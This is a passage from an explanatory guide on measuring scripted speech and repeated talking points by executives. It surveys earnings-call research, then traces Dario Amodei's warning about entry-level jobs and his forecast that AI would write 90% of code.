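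Lee concludes that investors notice the lack of spontaneity and take it as a bad sign. The evidence that they react badly to scripted answers is stronger than the evidence that they notice the scripting. Lee controlled for the current quarter's results, any surprise in the company's own forecasts, the balance of positive and negative words, and whether a manager refused to answer. But investors may have marked the shares down because the answers contained little information, without noticing that anyone was reciting. The effect is also small, with a difference of about 0.6 percentage points between the most and least scripted groups. A single company's shares often move by several percent after a call, so nobody could infer much from one scripted performance.

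Questions may also be easier to foresee when the news is bad. A company that has just lost its largest customer knows what analysts will ask and would be careless not to prepare an answer. The answer is then scripted because the news is bad, and the manager may not want to hide anything. An investor could still use scripting as a warning sign, but it would be unfair to treat it as evidence of concealment.

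### Later research

*Say It Again Sam* (Ang, 2017) later repeated the comparison using every word that managers spoke, in 19,309 observations from the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies. Share returns were higher when the answers differed more from the presentation, and the answers differed more when analysts took a larger part in the call. This agrees with Lee, but a measure that includes every word mixes style with subject matter, so a manager's answers can score as different simply because an analyst raised a new topic.

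In *Executives vs. Chatbots*, Bai, Boyson and colleagues (2024) used a more elaborate method to look for new information in executives' answers. For 104,932 calls, they gave ChatGPT a summary of the prepared remarks and the earlier questions and answers, asked it to answer the next question as a top executive would, and measured how much the real answer differed in meaning. *Executives vs. Chatbots* reports that the size of this difference strongly predicts how easily investors can trade the shares. An answer that a chatbot can guess from the prepared remarks probably adds little to them. But it wasn't necessarily scripted, because a manager could think of the obvious answer on the spot.

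Scripted answers can also contain new information. Druz, Petzev and colleagues (2020), in *When Managers Change Their Tone, Analysts and Investors Change Their Tune*, point out that managers can prepare an answer to a likely question in order to release information while appearing only to respond. They measured negative words in 100,000 calls. When managers' answers became more negative than in the previous quarter, earnings tended to fall, even after allowing for the tone of the press release, the presentation and the analysts' questions. Analysts and share prices responded, but by too little. The study measured tone rather than scripting, but its results suggest that investors miss some of the information in live answers.

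Other researchers have studied evasion, which can be spontaneous rather than scripted. Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021), in *Non‐Answers During Conference Calls*, found that about 11 percent of analysts' questions get no real answer. Negative, complicated or detailed questions are more likely to go unanswered, and so are questions about trade secrets, especially where competition is intense. Barth, Mansouri and Wöbbeking identified 1,364 three-word phrases that signal non-answers. Investors appear to dislike them. *Analysis of earnings calls*, from the German economic research institute IWH, reports lower share returns after calls that obstruct the flow of information. Liang and Carrasco Kind (2025), in *How do managers' non-responses during earnings calls affect analyst forecasts*, found wider bid-ask spreads after non-responses, as Lee had after scripting.

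Software can now label evasive answers about as consistently as people do, but it sometimes mistakes hedging for evasion. Ma, Lin and Yang (2026), in *EvasionBench*, trained a small language model to sort answers into direct, intermediate and fully evasive. It scored 84.9 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Two human annotators agreed on 89 of 100 answers. About half of the model's errors were direct answers that it marked as partly evasive, typically because the manager had hedged. For example, when an analyst asked whether an event was still expected, the manager replied, "We do expect it to occur soon", which people counted as direct but the model did not. AI executives hedge a great deal, so the same software would probably label too many of their answers evasive.

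Two studies from late 2026 tested whether calls can warn of trouble with a company's accounts. Both score their models on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing which of two companies will have the problem and 1 is picking correctly every time. *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (Efe, Sapra and Ahmed, 2026) compared 109 calls by companies that later had to correct their published accounts with 218 calls by similar companies that did not. A model that used the transcripts scored 0.63. A model that used only public facts, such as the company's size, age and losses, scored 0.65, and adding the transcripts produced no detectable improvement. The words of a call may therefore reflect what kind of company is speaking more than what its managers are hiding. A separate rating of how evasive the answers were scored 0.57, which is too close to chance to show whether evasiveness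 predicts a correction.

This doesn't refute Lee. Most corrections fix honest errors, which managers may not know about at the time of the call and so can't be hiding, and with only 109 cases the study could have missed a useful effect. But it does show how easily a model can learn the wrong thing. When the same study hid the names in the transcripts and asked a large language model which company was speaking, the model gave the exact stock-market symbol 66 percent of the time. This is also a concern for the chatbot comparison, because Bai and colleagues told ChatGPT to ignore anything after a given date, but a model that recognises the company may still draw on what later happened to it.

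The voice seems to carry more information than the words. *Lie to me* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) used recordings of 1,039 calls to predict which companies would file their accounts late. A checklist of evasive behaviour, applied to the text, scored 0.55, while a model that used the audio of the questions and answers scored about 0.9. Two results cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that the recordings reveal evasiveness. The length of the call alone scored 0.71, perhaps because smaller companies hold shorter calls and more often file late. When Chen and Zhang shuffled the sound within each call, which destroys the timing of question and reply, the model still scored 0.83. It may have been responding partly to a poor telephone line or a certain type of company.

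### From an earnings call to a podcast

Anyone can apply Lee's measure directly to Zuckerberg or Nadella, because Meta and Microsoft hold earnings calls. OpenAI is not yet listed and holds none, so outsiders mostly hear Altman on podcasts and stage. Podcast guests rarely read out a statement first, so there is usually nothing to compare their answers with.

The obvious substitute is text the executive prepared for another occasion, such as a keynote speech, an essay or a blog post. Some evidence suggests this could work. In *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry*, Iakovlev and Littvay (2026) checked videos of 23 Donald Trump campaign speeches to see which ones he gave with a teleprompter. Function words separated the 14 teleprompter speeches from the nine improvised ones almost perfectly. A teleprompter speech in which Trump often left the script tended to fall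 between the two groups. The study compared each speech with both a scripted and an improvised profile of Trump, which is a better design for podcasts than a single baseline. For Altman, that would mean collecting keynotes he is known to have read and conversations he could not have prepared for, then checking that function words can distinguish the two before comparing an interview with both.

A keynote is a better baseline than an essay because the executive wrote it, or had it written, to be spoken. Essays and blog posts differ from interviews in format as well as preparation, and format also affects style. Iakovlev and Littvay also examined reports by analysts who work for the US Congress, and found that one analyst's short and long reports could look like the work of different people. An interview might therefore look spontaneous next to Altman's 2024 essay on superintelligence only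 because it isn't an essay. An essay may also contain habits that come from an editor or an AI writing tool rather than the executive.

Transcripts lose information too. *Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?* (2023) notes that they may lack the punctuation and spelling habits that help identify writers. The method that Iakovlev and Littvay used on function words was designed for texts of about 1,500 words or more. A whole podcast easily exceeds that, but a single answer about when AGI will arrive might run to 150 words, too few for the method to show whether it was scripted.

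Software that analyses sound needs no baseline text. *Classification of Spontaneous and Scripted Speech for Multilingual Audio* (Elisha, McDowell and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by Spotify researchers, describes a model trained on about 1,900 podcast episodes. The model correctly identified 95 percent of the spontaneous episodes and 77 percent of the scripted ones. But the researchers left out shows labelled "Interview", along with other formats they considered ambiguous or irrelevant. The model learned to distinguish a narrated documentary from a chat between friends, which is much easier than distinguishing a rehearsed answer from a spontaneous one.

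How often an executive evades questions also depends on the interviewer. Analysts ask about weak points because their clients have money at stake, and Gow and colleagues found that hard questions are the ones that produce non-answers. A podcast host who admires the guest will ask fewer of them. If an executive seldom evades a question on such a show, the reason may be the host's easy questions more than the executive's candor.

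The quarterly result is the hardest part of Lee's method to replace when studying AI interviews. Lee could link scripting to bad news because the earnings soon arrived, but a forecast about AI may take years to resolve and often has no agreed test. It is also unclear what a scripted answer would indicate. On an earnings call, an executive with something to hide is most likely hiding a disappointing quarter. An AI executive who recites a careful answer about the next model might be hiding slow progress, which would make the company's larger claims hype, or a system better than outsiders expect, which would be underhype. The second possibility is serious because companies tend to withhold trade secrets where competition is intense. A scripted answer might also be sincere and correct.

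Lee's practical advice is easier to apply to interviews than the measure is. Some chief executives aren't fluent speakers and prefer to have every answer laid out in advance, so an outsider who doesn't know a speaker's usual manner can't infer much from a polished performance. Lee told the American Accounting Association that it is better to "listen for shifts between spontaneous answers and what sound like scripted ones", because a shift suggests a sensitive subject. The rest of the interview serves as the baseline, so the listener doesn't need an essay or keynote by the same speaker for comparison.

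*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) treats fillers, repetitions, hesitations and corrections on podcasts as evidence that nobody is reading from a script. If an executive hesitates through questions about childhood and management, then answers one about job losses in four complete sentences without an "um", that is a reason to look for the same sentences in other interviews. It could also mean only that the executive has answered the question many times before. Recordings are better for this check than published transcripts, which often leave out fillers and false starts.

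## Tracing a repeated message: Dario Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs

Dario Amodei's best-known prediction about work is that AI could remove half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. He has discussed it with television presenters, podcast hosts and bankers since May 2025, so it is a good case for learning to trace a message across interviews. In these interviews, journalists have stuck more closely to the prediction's best-known wording than Amodei has.

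### Eight appearances

The warning became news on 28 May 2025, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported an interview with Amodei at Anthropic's office in San Francisco. The next day he spoke to CNN's Anderson Cooper, and Duffy's CNN report on that interview took the jobs figures from Axios. In July Alex Kantrowitz raised the subject at the start of Big Technology Podcast's *AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025). Amodei returned to it in November on the television programme *60 Minutes*, and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* summarises his appearance.

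In January 2026 Amodei appeared with Demis Hassabis at Davos (The Decoder, *Deepmind and Anthropic CEOs expect AI to hit entry-level jobs and internships*, 2026). Soon afterwards he published a 38-page essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) printed long extracts. That spring Emily Chang interviewed him for her programme *The Circuit*, and Bloomberg Originals published the interview as *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*. He also shared a stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase (Lichtenberg, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, 2026).

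In the "Wording" column below, quotation marks enclose only Amodei's own words.

| Date | Occasion | Wording | Horizon | Unemployment | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | Axios interview | AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs | 1–5 years | 10–20% | Unknown |
| 29 May 2025 | CNN, with Cooper | Half of such jobs (CNN, citing Axios); "it's broader and it's moving faster" | 1–5 years | Up to 20% | Unknown |
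| 30 July 2025 | Podcast, with Kantrowitz | Kantrowitz gave the figure; Amodei spoke of "the duty to warn the world" | None | None | "What's gotten into you?" |
| 16 November 2025 | *60 Minutes* | Half of such jobs; the impact will be "broad" | Within 5 years | A spike, no figure | Unknown |
| January 2026 | Davos, with Hassabis | Half of office jobs for young professionals could vanish | 1–5 years | None | Unknown |
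| 26 January 2026 | Essay | "AI will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs" | 1–5 years | None in that passage | None, as he chose the subject |
| 30 April 2026 | *The Circuit*, with Chang | Chang gave the figure; Amodei was "still pretty concerned" | 1–5 years, in Chang's question | "High unemployment", no figure | "Is it still 50 percent or is it higher" |
| 5 May 2026 | On stage with Dimon | "If you automate 90% of the job, then everyone does the 10%" | None | None | A discussion of AI and work |

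Bloomberg released *The Circuit* on 10 June 2026, but a photograph caption in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (2026) dates the interview to 30 April. The recording date is the right one for comparing wording, because a speaker can't have borrowed a phrase from a later event.

The figure of a half appears in seven of the eight rows, but it is inside quotation marks only in the essay. Axios, CBS and The Decoder paraphrased Amodei, CNN relied on Axios, and Kantrowitz and Chang supplied the figure in their questions. Amodei very probably said something close to it in May 2025. Two weeks later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Amodei had raised concerns about entry-level jobs and "stands by these positions". But anyone who searched the news coverage for the phrase would credit him with a consistency that comes largely from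 reporters copying one another.

Later accounts don't always repeat the warning accurately. "Bloodbath" was Axios' word, but Lichtenberg later wrote of Amodei's "repeated warnings of an imminent white-collar bloodbath". CNN (2025) titled a video clip as though he had said that AI could wipe out "all" entry-level white-collar jobs. In the essay, Amodei wrote "will disrupt", which is more certain than "could wipe out" but describes a smaller effect, since a disrupted job may still exist. Fortune (2026) nevertheless reported a prediction that half of the jobs "will be eliminated". When Chang asked whether the figure was still 50 percent, Amodei said he didn't know exactly. But the transcript site CEOInterviews.AI lists as a key takeaway in its summary of *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026) that he "still expects" 50 percent.

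### Collecting the text and splitting it into claims

Tracing a message should start with full transcripts, because a reporter may print one sentence from an hour of conversation. Each transcript should separate the speakers and keep the question before every answer. Duplicates should be removed so that one appearance isn't counted twice. For example, KRDO, a Colorado television station, ran CNN's stories about the Cooper interview on its website. Machine transcripts should also be checked against the recording. One transcript of *The Circuit* has "ADX growth" where the speaker said "80x growth".

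The next step is to split the text into claims that could each be true or false independently. Axios' opening sentence contains at least two, one about jobs and one about unemployment, both over one to five years. They need separating because speakers and reporters often repeat only one. CBS kept the claim about half the jobs and the five years but gave no unemployment figure. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth and* describes an interview at Davos in which Amodei told the *Wall Street Journal* that the economy might grow by 5 to 10 percent with unemployment at 10 percent.

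Language models can split texts into separate points. In *Talking Point based Ideological Discourse Analysis in News Events*, Nakshatri, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used one to extract up to four points from each of 6,141 news articles about 24 events. They call these "talking points", but they mean any key element of an article, whether or not anyone planned it. Their method therefore finds recurring themes, and somebody still has to work out whether a theme was a prepared message.

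### Scoring the overlap

The simplest way to compare two claims is to count the word sequences they share. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct sequences that appear in both texts divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two texts together. It ranges from 0, when the texts share no sequences, to 1, when they contain the same set of sequences.

Two remarks Amodei made on consecutive days are short enough to score by hand. He suggested to Axios that AI companies might pay about 3 percent of their revenue to the government, and added, "Obviously, that's not in my economic interest". On CNN the next day, he again suggested a tax on AI companies and said it was "definitely not in my economic interest to say that".

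If we use sequences of two words, the Axios remark contains six: "obviously that's", "that's not", "not in", "in my", "my economic" and "economic interest". The CNN remark contains eight: "definitely not", "not in", "in my", "my economic", "economic interest", "interest to", "to say" and "say that". Four appear in both, so

Jaccard similarity = 4 ÷ (6 + 8 − 4) = 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4

The subtraction stops the shared pairs from counting twice. Longer sequences make the test stricter, and with three-word sequences the score falls to 3 ÷ 9, or 0.33. Comparing individual claims rather than whole interviews matters because two hour-long interviews could contain the same rehearsed sentence and still score close to zero if everything else in them differs.

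Jaccard similarity misses paraphrases. On CNN, Amodei said of the AI boom that "it's bigger and it's broader and it's moving faster than anything has before". On *60 Minutes*, he worried that "it will be broad and it'll be faster than what we've seen" with earlier technology. These are plainly the same thought six months apart, but they share only one of 21 distinct pairs of adjacent words, "faster than", which gives a score of about 0.05.

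### Finding and confirming paraphrases

Researchers use sentence embeddings to catch paraphrases. A language model converts each sentence into a long list of numbers, and is trained to produce similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. Software then compares the lists using cosine similarity, the formula that Lee applied to function words.

Comparing two embeddings takes little compute, which matters when there are many pairs. With *n* sentences there are *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 1,000 sentences produce 499,500. Asking a powerful language model about every pair would be expensive. To merge duplicate questions in a system for grading reports, *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept only the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9 and asked a language model to confirm that those were duplicates.

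Their cut-off would probably be too strict for interviews. They chose it by trying values on a small set of queries, and their duplicates were plain questions, such as two ways of asking the height of the Statue of Liberty. People restate things more loosely in conversation. Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024), in *What's Mine becomes Yours*, studied how hosts on NPR and CNN restate what their guests have just said. In one exchange, a guest mentioned commentating on a papal mass for the 20th time, and the host replied that the guest had "been doing this for a while now". Most readers would recognise that as a restatement, but its similarity score was only 0.139. A lower cut-off would catch more cases like this but also more false matches, so it makes sense to test several values on pairs that people have already judged.

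People don't judge such pairs consistently. When a guest said that maybe the money would help and the host answered that it couldn't hurt, nine of 20 annotators called the reply a paraphrase. Across a balanced set of 100 exchanges, an individual annotator agreed with the majority about 71 percent of the time. The best software that Wegmann and colleagues tried scored between 0.73 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. At least two people should therefore check the important pairs and report any disagreements. One pair in Amodei's warning is hard to judge. He either repeated his forecast in January 2026 or softened it, depending on whether "disrupt 50%" is a paraphrase of "wipe out half".

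The last step is to group the confirmed pairs. Li and colleagues used single-link clustering, which puts two sentences in the same group whenever a chain of matches connects them. The meaning can drift along the chain. "AI will wipe out half of these jobs" might match "AI will disrupt half of these jobs", which might match "AI will change half of these jobs", which might match "AI will improve half of these jobs". The group would then contain both a warning and a sales pitch, so somebody has to read the groups. Nakshatri and colleagues used a different clustering method and still had to merge overlapping groups and remove inconsistent ones.

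Amodei's quotes repeat the idea of fast growth alongside high unemployment more clearly than any other, including his warning about half of entry-level jobs. He told Axios in May 2025 that he could imagine the economy growing at 10 percent a year while "20% of people don't have jobs". At Davos he told the *Wall Street Journal* that this was "not a combination we've almost ever seen before". That week, according to a little-known website, Stellar Moments, he told Bloomberg it wasn't "a macroeconomic combination we've ever seen before". He spoke to Chang of a "very unusual combination of very fast GDP growth and high unemployment".

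### Separating a script from a habit

Most people with a settled opinion will answer a repeated question in much the same words each time, so a fair test has to allow for that. One control is to check whether the speaker repeats himself more on the suspected message than on subjects that don't matter to a press office, such as his childhood.

Kantrowitz and Chang both included the jobs figure in their questions, so if Amodei had repeated it, that would have been weak evidence of a script. The comparison should leave out words the interviewer has just used and discount phrases that other speakers use in the same situation. Almost any executive who proposes a tax on their own industry might add that it is "not in my economic interest". Amodei was making the same proposal on both days, so the score of 0.4 doesn't suggest a script.

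The same wording in answer to different questions is harder to explain innocently, because bridging produces that pattern. On 30 April, Chang asked Amodei whether his figure was still 50 percent, and he talked about what happens when "you automate 90% of the job". (This 90 percent is unrelated to his forecast about AI writing code.) Five days later, beside Dimon, he used the phrase again. He may have prepared the line for a week of appearances, but on stage he credited the argument to two economists, Alex Imas and Torsten Slok, so he may simply have been reading them. Both conversations were also about jobs. The same words in answer to a question about, say, Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon would be much more suspicious.

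Another sign of a talking point is that several colleagues use the same phrase within days. Fortune (2025) quoted two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, about a week after the Axios interview. Douglas thought the automation of white-collar work "very likely" in two years and "almost overdetermined in five", and Bricken expected it within five. They share a five-year horizon and a general outlook with Amodei, but no distinctive wording. Colleagues who work together and have the same test results would probably agree this much without talking points.

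In July 2026 another of Amodei's colleagues, Anthropic's head of economics Peter McCrory, disagreed publicly. He wrote that he didn't see a significant effect of AI on the American labour market and didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. Anthropic probably wouldn't have let him publish that if it were enforcing a single message on jobs.

The third sign is wording that survives contrary evidence or the passing of time, and here Amodei's record is worse. In May 2025 he gave a horizon of one to five years, and in January 2026 he gave the same horizon again, which moved the outer date from May 2030 to January 2031. That is how people treat a slogan, though he may also have been careless with a phrase he knew by heart. He wasn't consistent, either. According to Stellar Moments, he told Bloomberg at Davos that the outer date was roughly four and a half years away,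 which is close to the four years and four months left on the May 2025 forecast.

When Chang asked Amodei directly about the number, he didn't repeat it and said only that he had "the same order of concerns". On 5 May, speaking with Dimon to a room of financial journalists, he argued that people might do ten times as much of the remaining tenth of their jobs. He had made the same argument to Chang when *The Circuit* was recorded on 30 April, but called it "the usual hump" and said that automation would eventually get close to 100 percent of the job. With Dimon he put more weight on the optimistic part, though he still warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies. Lichtenberg concluded from the 5 May remarks that Amodei was changing the narrative, either because he had updated his view or because the gloomier message had become too damaging while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon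 in court. Given the earlier interview, however, Amodei seems to have held one view that week and adjusted the emphasis for the journalists. In June, Lichtenberg reports, he was suggesting that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

On this evidence, Amodei seems more likely to be repeating and reworking his own opinion than following a company script, though better transcripts could change that judgment.

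### What the comparison cannot settle

Comparing texts can show that wording recurs, but not whether the speaker or the staff came up with it. A speaker whose wording varies may still be using talking points, because a well-trained executive can deliver the same message in different words each time. Determining whether a speaker used talking points, and who wrote them, requires other evidence, such as the briefing document or testimony from someone who saw it.

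No score can measure belief either. Amodei told Kantrowitz that he and Anthropic try to "say the things that we believe", but an insincere person would say that too. In his next answer, he put the chance that models would stop improving within two years at 20 or 25 percent, and said that everyone would make fun of his warnings if that happened. That answer is a better clue to his sincerity, because few press officers would script it. He also said that AI's effects on society were harder to predict than the technology, which is a reason to be wary of his jobs figures, since they are partly a forecast about adoption.

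### How other executives talk about jobs

Rival companies do not share Amodei's message. In April, Axios (2026) compared how three chief executives describe AI. Altman presents it as an inevitable force, like electricity. Amodei stresses risk and worst cases. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, describes a gradual extension of existing products and avoids sweeping predictions.

Altman wrote in September 2024 that "most jobs will change more slowly than most people think" and that he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has contradicted Amodei directly. In 2025 he said that AI would affect every job, but that workers were more likely to lose theirs to a colleague who used AI than to AI. *The Circuit* includes a clip in which he says that anyone who claims AI is wiping out jobs "is scaring people".

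Each of these messages suits the company behind it. Nvidia sells chips to the whole industry and would suffer from a public backlash. Google wants people to feel comfortable with AI inside products they already have. Anthropic earns about 80 percent of its revenue from businesses, which may see a warning about replaceable workers as a reason to buy. On CNN (2025), the presenter quoted a colleague who thought the warnings felt "more like an ad than a PSA", and Duffy suggested that Amodei might be managing his reputation with lawmakers. *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (Reason, 2025) complained that Amodei wanted the kind of regulation Anthropic could afford.

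Amodei told Chang that the accusation of cheap marketing "is itself cheap marketing", and that he talks about remedies in every interview. He did propose taxes when speaking to Axios and CNN, and he supported government-funded retraining when he appeared with Dimon. All four executives have self-interested motives, so we can't use self-interest to judge which of them is sincere.

Though their messages on jobs differ, Altman and Amodei may argue in similar ways. Emilio Barkett of Columbia University compared Altman's *The Intelligence Age* with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, two optimistic essays from the autumn of 2024. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, identifies four moves that both make:

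- They disclaim the role of prophet and then prophesy. Amodei writes that he dislikes AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", and goes on to predict that human lifespans will double.
- They present advanced AI as the next stage of history, as when Altman traces a path from the Stone Age to an "Intelligence Age".
- They concede a risk without letting it alter the conclusion. Altman raises the loss of jobs and quickly moves on to how rich the present would look to a lamplighter.
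- They make their companies seem necessary to the good future while hardly mentioning them.

Barkett argues that competitors have good reason to sound different, so when they make similar arguments, the likely cause is their shared position as builders of the technology. Barkett acknowledges that imitation and common market pressures may also contribute. A phrase search would probably miss this similarity because it lies in the structure of the argument.

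But the study covers only two essays and has no comparison group. Essays promoting fusion power or a new cancer drug might make all four moves too, which would mean the moves are typical of enthusiastic essays in general. Barkett partly anticipates this objection, arguing that ordinary hedges narrow the claims that follow them and Amodei's opening disclaimers don't, though another reader might disagree. Both essays are also about AI's benefits. Amodei's 2026 essay about AI's dangers would be a good test of whether he always subordinates risk to optimism, and the jobs warning suggests that he doesn't.

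### The warning against the employment data

Amodei's two original figures are consistent only at the low end of his unemployment range. *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, puts entry-level white-collar jobs at less than 15 percent of the American labour force. Losing half of them would put less than 7.5 percent of the labour force out of work, even if nobody who lost such a job found another. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, so it would rise to just under 12 percent at most. Reaching 20 percent would also take heavy losses among experienced or manual workers, or a recession set off by the first layoffs.

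The best support for the warning comes from the Stanford University economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues, who have used payroll records to follow young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that the decline in these workers' employment persists when he excludes the whole technology industry. By April 2026 the effect was growing by about half a percentage point a month. In August, in a paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers.

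McCrory's figures seem to conflict with this, because he found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. He also noted that companies had slowed their hiring of young people in exposed occupations, which helps reconcile the two results because American statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who never gets a first job as an analyst doesn't count as an unemployed analyst, so a fall in hiring can shut out young people without raising unemployment in the occupation.

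Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, caused at least part of the decline.

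If the Stanford gap kept widening from 19 percent by half a point a month, it would pass 40 percent by May 2030. That is close to the half of entry-level jobs in Amodei's warning, but the gap covers only one age group in the most exposed occupations. It also compares these young people with their peers instead of counting lost jobs, and some of them will be working elsewhere. Amodei would presumably reply that AI improves exponentially, so a straight line understates the future effect.

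On the evidence available in December 2026, the warning is hype, and the unemployment figure is much more so than the jobs figure. It could still prove correct. The unemployment forecast will be easy to check because governments publish the rate every month. But nobody keeps an official count of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Amodei has never specified one, so people may still be arguing about the jobs forecast after the deadline passes in May 2030.

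## Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code

The deadline for Amodei's forecast about programming has passed, unlike the one for his warning about jobs, and people still disagree about whether the forecast came true. He made it on 10 March 2025, when Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked him on stage how AI would affect employment. Amodei used programming as his example because AI was improving fastest there.

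In the transcript published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said of a world in which AI writes 90 percent of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. The first forecast gives a number and a deadline, since the six months ended on 10 September 2025. The second also has a date, but no outcome could have proved it wrong because he said "may".

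He then said programmers would still have to specify what an app was for, settle the overall design, make the code work with other people's and judge whether it was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive while those tasks still needed people, but thought it would eventually take over "all those little islands" as well. He digresses and interrupts himself to give the date, so the answer sounds more like an estimate made on the spot than a talking point.

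### How the press retold it

Three days later Fortune ran a photograph of Amodei with a caption saying that by "this time next year" AI would be writing all code, with no "may". The accompanying article, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025), quoted the hedge correctly and included the remark about programmers. Business Insider's opening sentence, which Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) reprinted a year later, kept a "could" but said that AI "and not software developers" would write the code. Someone who read only the caption or the opening sentence would have thought Amodei was predicting that programmers would no longer be needed within a year.

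Some errors made the forecast bolder, but others made it easier to fulfil. In January 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) gave it as "up to 90%" within six to nine months, adding "up to" and lengthening the timeframe.

### Which code counts

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. His phrase "the world" suggests code everywhere, but he introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which could refer to code at Anthropic.

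He also didn't say what counts as AI writing code. Programmers usually count the lines they merge into a company's shared codebase. They also generate a lot of code they never merge, such as discarded drafts and short scripts they run once to check something. AI is especially good at producing those scripts, so including them raises its share.

In early September 2025, two reporters at The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how the forecast had turned out. Claude gave it an F and, citing industry surveys, estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of all code but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but both figures are far below 90 percent. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the startup Julius AI, told the reporters that 90 percent was believable for front-end code, the part of a website or app that users see, but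 that the share was much lower for the code running behind it.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the most careful check, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, about a month after the deadline. He gave Amodei the benefit of the doubt by applying the forecast to Anthropic alone. He counted the kind of code that employees write or might have written, probably as measured by what they merge, and excluded code that models produce during their own training. His percentages are informed estimates based on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check them.

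| Code counted | AI's share around the deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All code that anyone generates | About 40% (The Information) | False |
| All code that reaches production | 20–25% (The Information) | False |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% (Redwood Research) | False |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Probably closer to 90% than 50% (Redwood Research) | Possibly true |
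| Code merged by a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% (Redwood Research) | True, but he hadn't limited the forecast to a few teams |

The forecast is true only if the count includes throwaway scripts or excludes most of the company. Greenblatt thinks most listeners would have taken it to mean merged code, and that seems right. A programmer who says she wrote a thousand lines last week usually isn't counting the ones she deleted.

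### From "absolutely true" to "on many teams"

Amodei discussed the forecast again in September 2025, as the six months ended. He said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude", and that people thought he had been wrong because the company hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers. Few serious critics were judging the forecast by layoffs. The forecast had also failed if the true figure was 70 percent, the low end of his range.

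Some weeks later, Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, interviewed Amodei. Amodei recalled the prediction and said that some people thought it was wrong, but that within Anthropic and several companies it worked with, "that is absolutely true". Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei answered that it was so "on many teams", and "not uniformly". In response to a simple request for clarification, he had narrowed his claim from the whole company to many of its teams, without pointing out the change. Several articles then reported the broader claim.

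Greenblatt thinks Amodei had a vague idea of the share and expressed it in a misleading way that favoured his forecast. On that account, Amodei was careless and didn't set out to deceive, although the carelessness was convenient for a company that benefits when AI seems to be advancing quickly. An Anthropic employee also gave the 90 percent figure at a conference called The Curve, and Greenblatt regards that claim as simply false. He trusts precise claims in Anthropic's formal documents much more than Amodei's remarks, because more people check the claims in those documents. He urged the company to publish the number and explain how it measured the share.

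### What one missed forecast is worth

Greenblatt also estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei. If "three to six months" meant a best guess of about four and a half, Amodei presumably thought that six months would probably be enough. Amodei hadn't stated a probability, so Greenblatt assumed 65 percent. Greenblatt had expected the forecast to fail, and estimated that he would have gained "a little over 1 bit" on Amodei.

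The bit here is a unit of the log score, a standard way of marking forecasts. A forecaster's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Someone who was certain and right scores 0, and everyone else scores below 0. Greenblatt didn't publish a probability of his own, so suppose that a sceptic gave the forecast a 25 percent chance. It failed, an outcome to which Amodei had given 35 percent and the sceptic 75 percent:

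Amodei's score = log₂(0.35) ≈ −1.5

Sceptic's score = log₂(0.75) ≈ −0.4

Sceptic's gain = log₂(0.75 ÷ 0.35) ≈ 1.1 bits

A gain of 1.1 bits means the sceptic gave the actual outcome a little over twice the probability that Amodei did. An investor who had trusted them equally should now favour the sceptic by about two to one. If AI had reached 90 percent in time, Amodei would have gained log₂(0.65 ÷ 0.25), or about 1.4 bits, because he had given that outcome the higher probability.

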